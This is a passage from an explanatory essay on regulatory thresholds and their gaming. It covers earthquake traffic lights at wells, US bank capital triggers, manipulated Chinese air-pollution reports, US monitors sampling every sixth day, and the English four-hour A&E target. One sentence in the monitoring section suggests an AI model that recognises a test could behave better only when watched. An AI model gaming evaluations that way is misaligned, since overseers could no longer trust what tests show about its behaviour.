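Stopping early also costs money. Mignan and colleagues put the loss at 21.9 million francs for each abandoned well. A plant's standard costs are 483 million francs, and it produces 1.38 billion kilowatt-hours over its lifetime. If operators abandon a well with probability $\pi$, the price of electricity must rise by $21.9\,\pi/(1-\pi)$ million francs divided by that output. When $\pi$ is 50%, the increase is 1.6 centimes per kilowatt-hour, on a base price of 35. When $\pi$ is about 82%, it is 7 centimes, enough to cancel the plant's income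 from selling heat. Building the plant far from houses, or near houses that can withstand earthquakes, would avoid most of this cost.

### Can anyone forecast the earthquakes in time?

An adaptive threshold depends on an accurate forecast. Király-Proag and colleagues tested two forecasting models on data from Basel and from Soultz-sous-Forêts in France, using the record up to a given moment to forecast the next three days. One model extrapolated from the volume injected, and the other simulated how pressure spread through the rock. Neither was consistently better. Both tended to predict too few earthquakes around the time the pumps stopped and shortly afterwards, which is when a red light takes effect. Both also gave the largest earthquake at Basel a very small probability.

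Clarke and colleagues had more success at the first Preston New Road well, where they made forecasts during the operation. They used the ratio of total seismic moment to injected volume to estimate the largest earthquake to expect from further pumping. When they treated each section of the well separately, some earthquakes exceeded the forecast. Several sections were feeding water into one fault, which the survey before drilling had not shown. Once they pooled those sections, they forecast a maximum magnitude of 1.7, and the largest earthquake was 1.5.

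The forecast thus depended on knowing which water had reached which fault. The team learned this from a downhole array that recorded more than 39,000 tiny earthquakes, nearly all of which a regional network of seismometers would have missed. Cuadrilla then moved to sections it hoped would avoid the fault, but some of them met it anyway and triggered two more red lights.

Engineers in Helsinki stimulated a deep geothermal well without an earthquake above magnitude 2, the limit set by local authorities, according to PreventionWeb's *Improved risk management for geothermal systems*. They adjusted the pumping as earthquakes occurred. This is encouraging, but without a comparable well where nobody adjusted the pumping, it is hard to tell how much the adjustments contributed and how much was due to the rock.

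Schultz and colleagues calculated the magnitude at which Britain's red lights should have been set if red meant abandoning the well. For each location, they ran 3,000 simulations of the earthquakes that could occur after injection stopped, and estimated how many households would feel them, how many homes would be damaged, and the risk of death. They judged what the public would tolerate by comparing earthquakes that drew little reaction, such as the magnitude 1.6 at Preston New Road, with the magnitude 2.9 that ended the industry. The thresholds range from 1.2 to 2.5, with about 1.3 around Manchester and 2.3 on the less populated coast near Scarborough. These thresholds leave a 50% chance that the harm will exceed the tolerated level, so a more cautious regulator would set them lower.

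At Preston New Road, the calculated red-light threshold was about magnitude 1.7. It would not have stopped pumping at the second well in time, because the earthquake of 21 August measured 1.6. The researchers then adjusted the threshold for the share of earthquakes that occurred during pumping. This share is typically 86% worldwide, but it was 37% in the fifth section of the well, a sign that earthquakes after pumping stopped would be unusually large. The adjustment lowered the threshold by about 0.2 units, so the magnitude 1.6 earthquake would have ended the operation before the 2.1 and 2.9 earthquakes occurred. The same method would have allowed the first well to continue operating.

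The result is promising but fragile. Schultz and colleagues set the tolerances using the earthquakes at this well, and they caution that nobody has established how well a share measured in one section predicts the next. The fixed threshold also missed by only 0.1 units, well within the usual uncertainty of ±0.2, so a slightly different reading on 21 August could have made the fixed rule look successful.

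## Why did capital triggers fail to prevent the cost of bank failures?

Since 1991, American law has relied on a bank's capital to determine when supervisors must step in. But unlike an earthquake, which a seismometer records without the driller's cooperation, a bad loan shows up in capital only when the bank or an examiner writes down its value. This can take more than a year.

Congress passed the rule known as *prompt corrective action* after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too weakly against failing banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs the fund that repays depositors when a bank fails, and the rule's main purpose is to keep failures from costing the fund money. It sorts banks into five categories by capital. The thresholds below come from *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability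 Office (GAO), and had not changed since 1992.

| Category | Risk-based capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Few |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital, no dividends, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Raise new capital, limits on interest paid, possible replacement of managers |
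| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

The leverage ratio is a bank's core capital divided by its total assets. The risk-based ratio counts more kinds of capital and gives riskier assets more weight. A bank that falls below the threshold for either ratio drops to the lower category.

The limit is the point at which a bank's assets no longer cover its deposits, because the fund then has to pay the difference. A bank with 2% equity can still repay everyone, at least on paper, and that 2% is the rule's final margin.

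### How a bad loan reaches the capital ratio

Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, mostly loans, and owes its depositors $94 million, leaving $6 million of capital. A developer who borrowed $8 million stops paying, and the half-built flats that secure the loan would sell for only $4 million. The bank has lost $4 million, but its reported capital falls only as it recognises the loss.

| $ million | No loss recognised | 1 recognised | All 4 recognised |
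|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Deposits | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Capital | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Leverage ratio | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Category | Well capitalised | Well capitalised | Significantly undercapitalised |

With capital $K$, assets $A$ and recognised losses $r$, the reported ratio is

$$\frac{K - r}{A - r},$$

and it falls below a threshold $\theta$ once

$$r > \frac{K - \theta A}{1 - \theta}.$$

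This bank falls below the 4% threshold when $r$ passes about $2.1 million. Until then supervisors have no duty to act, even though the true loss is almost twice as large. If the bank recognises the whole loss at once, it skips a stage and ends up just above the threshold for closure.

Banks report their capital every quarter, but *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* (Peek and Rosengren, 1996) found that they often add to their loss reserves only after an examiner has identified the problem. How quickly the ratio reflects losses therefore depends on the time between examinations. Before the 1991 law required annual examinations, some banks went more than two years without one. The ratio also tends to overstate the health of troubled banks that have not been examined recently.

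### An early warning from New England

Peek and Rosengren tested the new thresholds on a banking crisis that had mostly passed by the time the rule took effect. They followed New England's federally insured commercial and savings banks from 1988 to 1994 and compared each bank's leverage ratio with the confidential ratings examiners gave it. The ratings run from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail) and cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash at short notice).

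During those years, the leverage ratios of 136 banks fell below the 4% threshold. Examiners had already rated 76% of these banks 4 or 5. Of the 182 banks that examiners downgraded to a rating of 4, only 15 had a leverage ratio under 4% at the time, and 31 had a ratio of 8% or more. But the ratings also lagged. Ten banks were still rated 1 or 2 when they crossed the threshold, and their last examinations were between five and eleven quarters old.

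Of the banks in the sample, 77 failed. Almost all of them crossed every threshold sooner or later, but at very different times.

| Signal | Failed banks it identified | Identified more than a year before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4 | 75 | 58 |
| Leverage ratio below 5% | 77 | 55 |
| Leverage ratio below 4% | 75 | 40 |
| Rating of 5 | 75 | 31 |
| Leverage ratio below 3% | 74 | 27 |

Peek and Rosengren proposed triggering the measures at a leverage ratio of 5% or at a rating of 4. A higher capital threshold has the advantage that anyone can check it. It would have caught 15 more of the failures over a year before they happened, but also 45 more banks that never failed. Peek and Rosengren had no estimate of what intervening in those banks would have cost. Some may have survived because supervisors intervened, so counting all 45 as false alarms probably overstates the problem.

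In a companion paper, *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?*, Peek and Rosengren concluded that the rule would have had "little, if any, effect" in New England. It would not have made supervisors act earlier or more severely than they did, or helped them identify problem banks they had missed.

### What happened to 569 banks

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list.

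All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, and the largest was 87%. For a bank closed with equity of 2%, a loss of 27.7% means its assets brought in, after costs, no more than about 70% of their recorded value. Some of that gap came from selling property loans in a collapsing market. Even so, the 2% margin was far too small to cover the unrecorded losses.

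Many banks also went through the stages too quickly for the measures to work. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or fewer below the threshold. Of the 270 banks, 108 skipped the undercapitalised stage, and 39 of those were already critically undercapitalised when they entered the process. Supervisors must close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days, so a plan to restore its capital is of little use.

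Another 25 banks failed without ever being undercapitalised in their quarterly reports. Their median loss was 29.1% of assets, about the same as for banks that had gone through the process. The similar losses do not prove the process was ineffective, because the two groups differed from the start. The 25 tended to be larger and may have had more capital, with fewer assets they could sell quickly and less reliable funding. GAO adjusted for deposits, bad loans and holdings of securities, and found that banks in the process cost the fund 1 to 3 percentage points less. That difference could easily be due to chance. If real, it would save $10 million to $30 million at a bank of average size.

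No adjustment of this kind can show whether the rule saved money, because the comparison includes only banks that failed. It leaves out the 30 that recovered, the 46 that merged or closed cheaply, and any bank that raised capital to stay above the threshold. The 25 were also subject to the rule and had the same reasons to avoid crossing the threshold. The study therefore estimates what difference crossing a threshold made for a failing bank. To estimate the effect of the rule itself, it would need similar banks in the same crisis that were not subject to such a rule.

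### Which numbers moved first?

Bad loans gave much earlier warning than capital did. GAO compared failed banks with healthy banks of similar type in the same states.

| Quarter | Bad loans at failed banks, share of assets | Bad loans at healthy banks, share of assets | Leverage ratio at failed banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| Late 2006 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 11.6% |
| Late 2007 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
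| Late 2008 | 8.7% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Mid-2009 | 11.3% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

By the end of 2007, the banks that later failed had three times as many bad loans as the healthy ones, but their leverage ratio was nearly double the 5% a bank needed to count as well capitalised. A year later, the ratio was still above that threshold.

GAO then built a statistical model to predict failure from five financial ratios that researchers had identified in the 1990s, plus an index of how concentrated a bank's lending was. An average bank in the model had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. Raising its share of bad loans by one standard deviation increased that chance to 7.8%. A one-standard-deviation increase in loan concentration raised it to 3.7%, while holding more securities, which a bank can sell for cash, reduced it to 2.3%.

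Capital predicted bank failure well only over a short period. A one-standard-deviation increase in capital cut a bank's chance of failing within a year almost to zero. When GAO extended the forecast to two years, the weight on capital in the basic model fell by more than three-quarters, while the weights on bad loans and earnings rose by about half. Capital is therefore a poor guide to which banks supervisors still have time to turn around.

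The model also identified the banks that the rule had missed. For banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalised, it gave an average chance of failure of about 20% in early 2008, compared with 3% for healthy banks. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because GAO fitted and tested the model on the same crisis and included only two healthy banks for each failed one. In the whole industry, healthy banks outnumbered failures by more than 20 to one, so a threshold on the model's output would produce many more false alarms if applied to every bank than the sample suggests.

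Used alone, the examiners' ratings that Peek and Rosengren had favoured explained failures within a year only about half as well as the financial ratios did in this crisis. The ratings also changed late and in jumps. Among 292 failed banks, 65% skipped the middle rating of 3, typically because they were downgraded from 2 to 4 in a single quarter.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

Supervisors had much of this information at the time. GAO checked 252 banks that failed between 2008 and 2010 and found that 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list at some point in their last two years. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators could also act before a bank's capital fell, by ordering it to stop risky lending, fining it or removing its managers.

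Regulators often used their enforcement powers late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed, and 28% received none until the last 90. One bank in GAO's case studies went on a watch list at the end of 2007. Examiners cut its rating from 2 to 4 in December 2008, but the regulator took no enforcement action until June 2009, eighteen months after the listing. The bank was undercapitalised by September and later failed.

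Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on. After June 2009, the share of failed banks that faced no action until the last 180 days before failure fell to 22%. This suggests that some of the earlier delay was avoidable, although by then examiners also knew much better what a failing bank looked like.

Earlier information therefore did not by itself produce earlier action. Buol and Vaughan's argument about discretion predicts this, since supervisors who can postpone an unpleasant decision have reasons to do so. But hesitation can also be sensible. The watch-list figure gives the share of failed banks that had been listed, but doesn't show how many listed banks survived. The FDIC had 888 banks on its list of problem banks in March 2011 and expected most of them to survive. In New England, only a third of the banks that examiners rated 4 later failed. GAO also had no comparison of losses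 between banks where regulators acted early and banks where they acted late, so it is unclear how much money prompt action would have saved.

Congress had tried to limit this discretion once before. The 1991 law also told regulators to set numerical standards for banks' asset quality and earnings, so that they would act before capital fell. In 1994 Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead. GAO later found that regulators made little use of this power. In the 1990s regulators also tried to include loan concentration in the capital ratios, but gave up because they couldn't find a reliable enough measure.

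### The regulators' defence

The Federal Reserve conceded in its reply to GAO that capital triggers are late and do not prevent losses to the fund, but defended the rule as a way to close hopeless banks on time and in an orderly way. The 90-day deadline gives the FDIC and potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank's loans, and FDIC officials said buyers then bid more. The deadline also helps state regulators, who often face heavy pressure to keep a local bank open and had closed few banks since the early 1990s.

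The FDIC also argued that banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. Of 28 specialists who answered GAO's question on this, 27 agreed that the rule gives banks a reason to avoid or fix a shortage of capital. If so, much of the benefit comes from banks that never enter the process and so never appear in the record of failures, and the size of that benefit is unknown. Peek and Rosengren's *How Well Capitalized Are Well-Capitalized Banks?* gives some reason for doubt, because many of the New England banks that failed or needed major intervention had been well capitalised before the crisis, but their extra capital was too small to cover their losses.

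Both agencies also objected to the choice of years. The Federal Reserve argued that limited access to new capital during the crisis explained troubled banks' failure to recover better than any weakness in the rule did. This is a fair explanation for why few banks recovered, but a weaker defence of the rule. Banks tend to get into trouble together, so a trigger that works only while investors will put money into weak banks will fail when supervisors most need it.

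GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other indicators. Of 28 specialists, 26 thought a trigger based on asset quality would improve the rule. The FDIC was wary, arguing that capital means the same thing at every bank, while other measures suit some banks better than others and could have unintended effects.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Rising interest rates can cause a loss that the capital ratio doesn't show, even when every borrower pays on time. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can keep it in its accounts at the original price. If the bank in the earlier example had $30 million in such bonds, it would have lost $6 million, which is all of its capital, and would still report a leverage ratio of 6%. It would have to record the loss only if withdrawals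 forced it to sell the bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) also blames the bank's risky strategy and weak management of risk and liquidity. Its assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. Much of its funding came from deposits above the insurance limit, which customers have a strong reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Signature Bank in New York, which had grown by 134%, failed the same week.

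Supervisors had been raising concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank since 2018. The Federal Reserve downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later (RegReport, *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities*, 2023). The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed. First Republic, another large bank that failed in 2023, had counted as well capitalised at every examination (Banking Exchange, *FDIC "Missed Opportunities" in First Republic Bank Supervision*).

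The first estimate of the cost to the insurance fund was $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank and $2.5 billion for Signature. By November 2024, GAO put the net loss from both at $3.2 billion.

A trigger based on growth would have flagged both banks more than a year before they failed, but it is much easier to choose the right indicator in hindsight. In GAO's model of the 2008 crisis, a bank with more securities looked safer because it could sell them quickly. In 2022, rising interest rates caused losses on many such securities, so a trigger fitted to the earlier crisis could have rated a bank full of long-term bonds as safer than its peers. GAO's March 2024 proposal was broader and mentioned interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management, though only some of these are easy to quantify.

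Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, argues for triggers based on unrealised losses and points out that regulators already have the legal power to add their own thresholds. Regulators considered doing so after GAO's 2011 report but left the rule unchanged. GAO therefore asked Congress in 2024 to consider requiring such triggers by law. Congress had taken no action by February 2026.

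Efforts to make discretion more predictable have also been slow. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for moving from a warning to an enforcement action, and recommended adding some. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating those procedures. It had also not finished an early intervention rule that Congress ordered in 2010 and that should have taken effect in January 2012. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve's position is that other regulations already do most of what Congress wanted.

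## What do operators do when they know where the threshold is?

The FDIC defended capital triggers by pointing out that banks hold extra capital to stay above them. But a bank that knows the threshold can also stay above it by putting off writing down a bad loan, and its quarterly report looks the same either way. Air pollution rules give better evidence of how operators behave, because satellites and weather stations observe the same air independently.

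Suppose an inspector samples the river below a dye works every Monday and cuts production whenever the reading passes 100. The owner might install a filter that brings the reading down to 60. It would be cheaper to run the works so that the reading stays at 98, or to save the dirtiest batches for Tuesdays. The owner could also write 99 in the log when the instrument shows 104, or switch the instrument off on bad days and blame a fault. Only the filter serves the rule's purpose. Running at 98 is allowed, but it leaves almost no margin for a late or slightly wrong reading. Saving dirty batches for Tuesdays, falsifying the log and switching off the instrument all make the river look cleaner than it is.

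### How altered reports show up in the counts

Researchers rarely know the true values, so they study how the reported ones are distributed. In the invented figures below, three cities each report a daily pollution index, and a day counts as clean if the index is 100 or less.

| Index | Days, honest city | Days, city that closes factories | Days, city that alters reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86–90 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
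| 91–95 | 120 | 140 | 120 |
| 96–100 | 110 | 120 | 150 |
| 101–105 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| 106–110 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 111–115 | 80 | 55 | 80 |

In the honest city, the counts fall gently from one band to the next. The city that closes factories when pollution builds up has more clean days, and its counts fall faster, but without a break at 100. The third city reports 40 days as 96–100 that belong in the band above, so its count drops from 150 to 60 at the threshold. If its 210 days in those two bands were split as in the honest city, about 100 would fall in the upper band, give or take 7. A count of 60 is more than five standard deviations too low. (Bad air comes in spells, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

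The usual test, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the threshold and compares their heights where they meet:

$$J = \ln f_{+} - \ln f_{-}.$$

Here $f_{-}$ is the height just below the threshold and $f_{+}$ is the height just above it. $J$ is close to zero if the counts are continuous. A value of −0.69 means readings just above the threshold are half as common as readings just below.

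The test assumes operators can't control the true value exactly. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, divide a city's pollution into a part the city controls and a random part, such as the effect of the weather. Closing factories lowers the first part, but the weather still puts days on both sides of 100. Real effort can therefore cause bunching below the threshold, but it should not cause a sudden drop right at the threshold. The test would miss cheating by a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because that would shift the whole distribution and leave no break.

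### China's blue-sky days

In 2000 China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities, on a scale from 0 to 500. A day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". Local environmental offices, which were part of the city governments, collected and reported the readings. From 2003 a city needed at least 80% blue-sky days in a year to qualify for a national environmental award, and from 2007 at least 85%. The count also affected how the central government rated local officials.

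Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, examined 126,688 daily reports from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. The cities reported an index of 99 on 1,367 days and 100 on 1,005 days, but 101 on only 509. On the fitted curves, readings just above the threshold of 100 were 54% less common than those just below it. This gap was 34% in 2000–2002 and 62% in 2003–2006, after the award gained its numerical target. It was 79% in cities that won the award and 41% in the others.

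The timing within the year also suggests that cities were responding to the target. In the year a city won the award, it was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report particle pollution just below the threshold if, at the end of September, it still needed blue skies on 60% of the remaining days rather than 10%. The average chance of such a report was 5.9%. But the gap at 100 stayed just as wide after cities had won, so the award can't have been the only motive.

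Ghanem and Zhang had confidential data on the pollutants used to calculate the index from 2001 to 2010. They found a suspicious break in the readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) in 61 of 111 cities, when five or six would be expected by chance. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day. They also compared similar cities in similar weather and found that suspicious reports were more likely on calm days with good visibility. Pollution disperses slowly without wind, and residents are less likely to doubt a good reading when they can see into the distance.

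Officials may have been able to lower a daily PM10 average without inventing numbers, because the average required only 12 hours of valid data. They could discard the worst hours and blame the equipment.

In *Turning a Blind Eye?*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2018) estimated how many days cities altered. They excluded PM10 readings from 10% below the threshold to 20% above it, then fitted a curve to the remaining days to estimate how many days should have been below the threshold. If a city reports 85% blue-sky days and the curve predicts 80%, about 5.9% of its reported blue-sky days look false. The average was 3.1%, or 8.5 days a year. The number was about 2.4 days higher under party secretaries (the most powerful city officials) with degrees from elite universities, perhaps because they had more to gain from promotion.

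The published version of the study, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (2020), estimates that Beijing manipulated the data for between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year, or about 208 days over the decade. The other cities that reported throughout averaged 94 days.

These figures cover only changes close to the threshold, so they leave out cities that moved their monitors to cleaner districts or cleaned the air around the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 rose by 35% as soon as China automated its monitoring, and stayed higher. Lowering readings by a few points on eight or nine days a year could not have hidden that much pollution. Residents also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change,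 which suggests that the old reports had misled them about the risk.

Automation did not end the conflict of interest either. Outside firms now operate the monitors, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that cities gave contracts to the firms assigned to measure their air. Pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed.

Even so, the old index did track air pollution. Chen and colleagues compared it with visibility recorded at weather stations and with satellite measurements of particles in the air. When the index was 10% higher, visibility was about 4% lower and the satellite measure about 4% higher, and the relationship was no weaker near 100. This is possible because reporting 104 as 99 hardly changes the overall pattern. The index could be used to compare cities or years, but the number of blue-sky days was much less reliable. Beijing announced 285 blue-sky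 days in 2009, up from 274 in 2008, while the average index on those days worsened from 66 to 71 in the researchers' data.

### Cleaner air one day in six

In the United States, a county that exceeds the federal limits on particle pollution faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose highway funding. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance, so anyone can find out which days will count.

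Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it.

Several checks support the view that the monitoring calendar caused the difference. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitoring site closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. So operators had been reducing pollution on monitored days more than moving it to unmonitored ones. An AI model that recognises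 a test could behave similarly.

Part of the effort seems to have come from local governments. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product factories were especially likely to have large gaps. These factories pollute heavily and often run below capacity, so they can probably adjust their schedules easily.

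If ground-level pollution follows the satellite readings, a 7% gap means that a county with a true average of 15.9 micrograms per cubic metre would report 15, the annual standard. Moving the threshold would probably not correct this bias, because the gap grows as a county nears the standard and would grow near the new threshold instead.

More frequent readings appear to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. A shorter review interval therefore leaves less room for gaming and also reduces overshoot.

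### Monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, aides and allies of New Jersey's governor closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station recorded nothing for 13 days, starting three days before the lanes closed. The EPA blamed an equipment fault.

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines the same monitor's record on 21 days between 2007 and 2014 for which officials had issued pollution alerts. The monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but about a third fewer on alert days. The agencies that run monitors often forecast pollution too, so they know when a bad day is coming. Federal rules typically let a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of its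 calculations.

The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. To allow for coincidence, they compared each monitor's record on alert days with its record on randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, monitors in counties that already violated a standard were 64% more likely to look suspicious. EPA officials suggested that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Even if that is the reason, the shutdowns remove the readings that matter most. Regulators could fill the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors, which would reduce the incentive to switch one off.

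### A target that saved lives

Bunching can also reflect a real improvement. Since 2004, hospitals in England have had to admit, discharge or transfer a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, at first 98% and from late 2010 95%. A hospital that missed the target in 2011–12 paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, twice the average payment for treating one. Managers who repeatedly missed the target risked their jobs.

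Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. Falsified times could also produce this spike, so the researchers checked the last digit of each recorded wait, which should be spread evenly from 0 to 9 if staff record times honestly. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of the records. A doctor, unlike a city waiting on the weather, can decide exactly when a patient leaves the department, so a sharp break at the threshold is possible without cheating.

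The researchers had no data from before the target, so they used the parts of the distribution far from four hours to estimate what waits would have been without it. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days. The result depends on the assumption that the patients staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. Age and other recorded characteristics supported this assumption, though the two groups could still have differed in unrecorded ways. The fall in deaths was concentrated among severely ill patients, whose waits had shortened most.

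Hospitals also admitted extra patients to wards merely to meet the target. Many of these patients received little further treatment, and the admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The target still worked because waiting time was closely tied to the harm. Shorter waits can themselves save lives, and the easiest way to report a shorter wait was to see the patient sooner, whereas in Chinese cities changing a reading was much easier than cleaning the air.

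### Taking advantage of the lag

An operator who knows that the indicator lags can expand before it moves. Suppose the hazard stands at 50, the threshold is 100, and the indicator lags by 20 days. If the hazard rises by 2 units a day, it crosses the threshold on day 25, but the crossing appears in the data on day 45, when the hazard has reached 140. An operator who expects restrictions may hurry to finish as much as possible before they begin. If that raises the hazard's growth to 5 units a day, the crossing appears on day 30, when the hazard has reached 200. With a limit of 140, the slower operator would just reach the limit by the time anyone saw the crossing, and the faster one would exceed it by 60 units.

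The growth rate in the margin formula is then partly the operator's choice. Designers who estimate it from past behaviour will set the margin too small, because the rule gives operators a reason to speed up. A bank, for instance, can make many risky loans in the year or more before the first losses appear in its capital ratio, and the restrictions that follow do not undo those loans. In Mignan and colleagues' model, a driller who pumps faster to finish before a red light also causes more earthquakes after shutdown, because their number rises with the flow rate at the moment the pumps stop.

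Bunching also removes officials' advance warning. Officials normally see an indicator climb through 80, 90 and 95 and can prepare for the next stage, as Austin's leaders did when admissions began to rise. If the operator holds the reported value at 99, officials see a steady number while the hazard continues to grow. A CUSUM chart would not help, because the readings no longer rise.

If an operator can hide a fraction $u$ of the hazard, the safe threshold falls in proportion:

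$$\theta \le (1-u)\,x_{\text{limit}}\,e^{-g(L+R+D)}.$$

The 35% jump after China automated its monitors implies that earlier reports showed about 74% of the true level, so $u$ was about 0.26. With that much concealment, the threshold in the earlier example would have to fall from 22% of the limit to 16%. When the concealment fails, the indicator may also skip a stage, leaving no time for the milder measures to work.

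A discontinuity test can reveal this behaviour, but usually only after years of reports. Ghanem and Zhang had a decade of daily readings for each city, whereas a bank that reports quarterly produces only 40 numbers in that time. An independent measurement, such as a satellite reading or a surprise inspection, can expose concealment much sooner. Regulators could also make it harder to stay just below a threshold by keeping its exact value secret.

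## Should a threshold be published or kept secret?

Secrecy makes a rule harder to evade, but it also spreads the threat of a penalty over more situations, so the threat is weaker in each. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the example of speeding drivers to work out when secrecy is worthwhile.

Suppose the police have one patrol car for ten stretches of road, and a driver gains $20 by speeding on any of them. If the police announce which stretch they are watching, any fine above $20 stops speeding there, but drivers still speed on the other nine. If the police keep it secret, a driver who speeds on any stretch has a one in ten chance of being fined. A fine of $300 then costs $30 on average, so drivers slow down on all ten stretches. A fine of $150 costs only $15 on average, so they speed on all ten. Secrecy therefore deters speeding only if the fine is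 more than ten times the gain.

In general, let $p$ be the share of the road the police can watch, $K$ the fine and $V$ the gain from speeding. Secrecy stops all speeding when

$$pK > V.$$

Announcing protects only the share $p$, but it works as long as the fine $K$ exceeds $V$. It is therefore better when $K$ is between $V$ and $V/p$.

Drivers also differ in how much they gain from speeding. If $F(z)$ is the share of drivers whose gain is below $z$, secrecy prevents a share $F(pK)$ of all speeding and announcing prevents $pF(K)$. Suppose half the drivers gain $10 and half gain $20. With a fine of $150, secrecy stops only the $10 drivers, but on every stretch, while announcing stops all drivers on one stretch in ten. Secrecy therefore prevents five times as much speeding.

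The police can also reveal part of the plan. If every driver gains $20 by speeding and the fine is $150, they can announce that the car is on one of seven named stretches. The average fine for speeding there is about $21, so drivers slow down on all seven stretches instead of one or none. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion about time, showing that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance.

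Lazear is mainly interested in school exams. Students who find learning hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, so teachers should tell them exactly what it will cover. Students who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know the questions.

### Why would a regulator hide its model?

Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in an imaginary severe recession. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8%, it must hold a buffer of 4 percentage points, plus enough to cover a year of dividends. This *stress test* is partly a way around the lag in capital ratios, because it counts losses before they happen. Leitner and Williams (2023) ask in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* whether the regulator should show banks the model that produces the estimates.

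Their theory, which Leitner and Williams (2020) set out in full in a working paper of the same name, simplifies the test to a pass or a fail. A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, $\omega$. The regulator has only its model's estimate, $s$, which tends to be higher when $\omega$ is higher. The bank gains $u(\omega)$ from the risky asset and wants it whatever its value. Society gains $v(\omega)$, which is positive only if $\omega$ is high enough. Events follow in this order:

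1. The regulator commits in public to a passing threshold and to a policy on revealing $s$.
2. The bank learns $\omega$ and the regulator learns $s$.
3. The regulator reveals as much about $s$ as it promised.
4. The bank chooses an asset.
5. The regulator runs the test.

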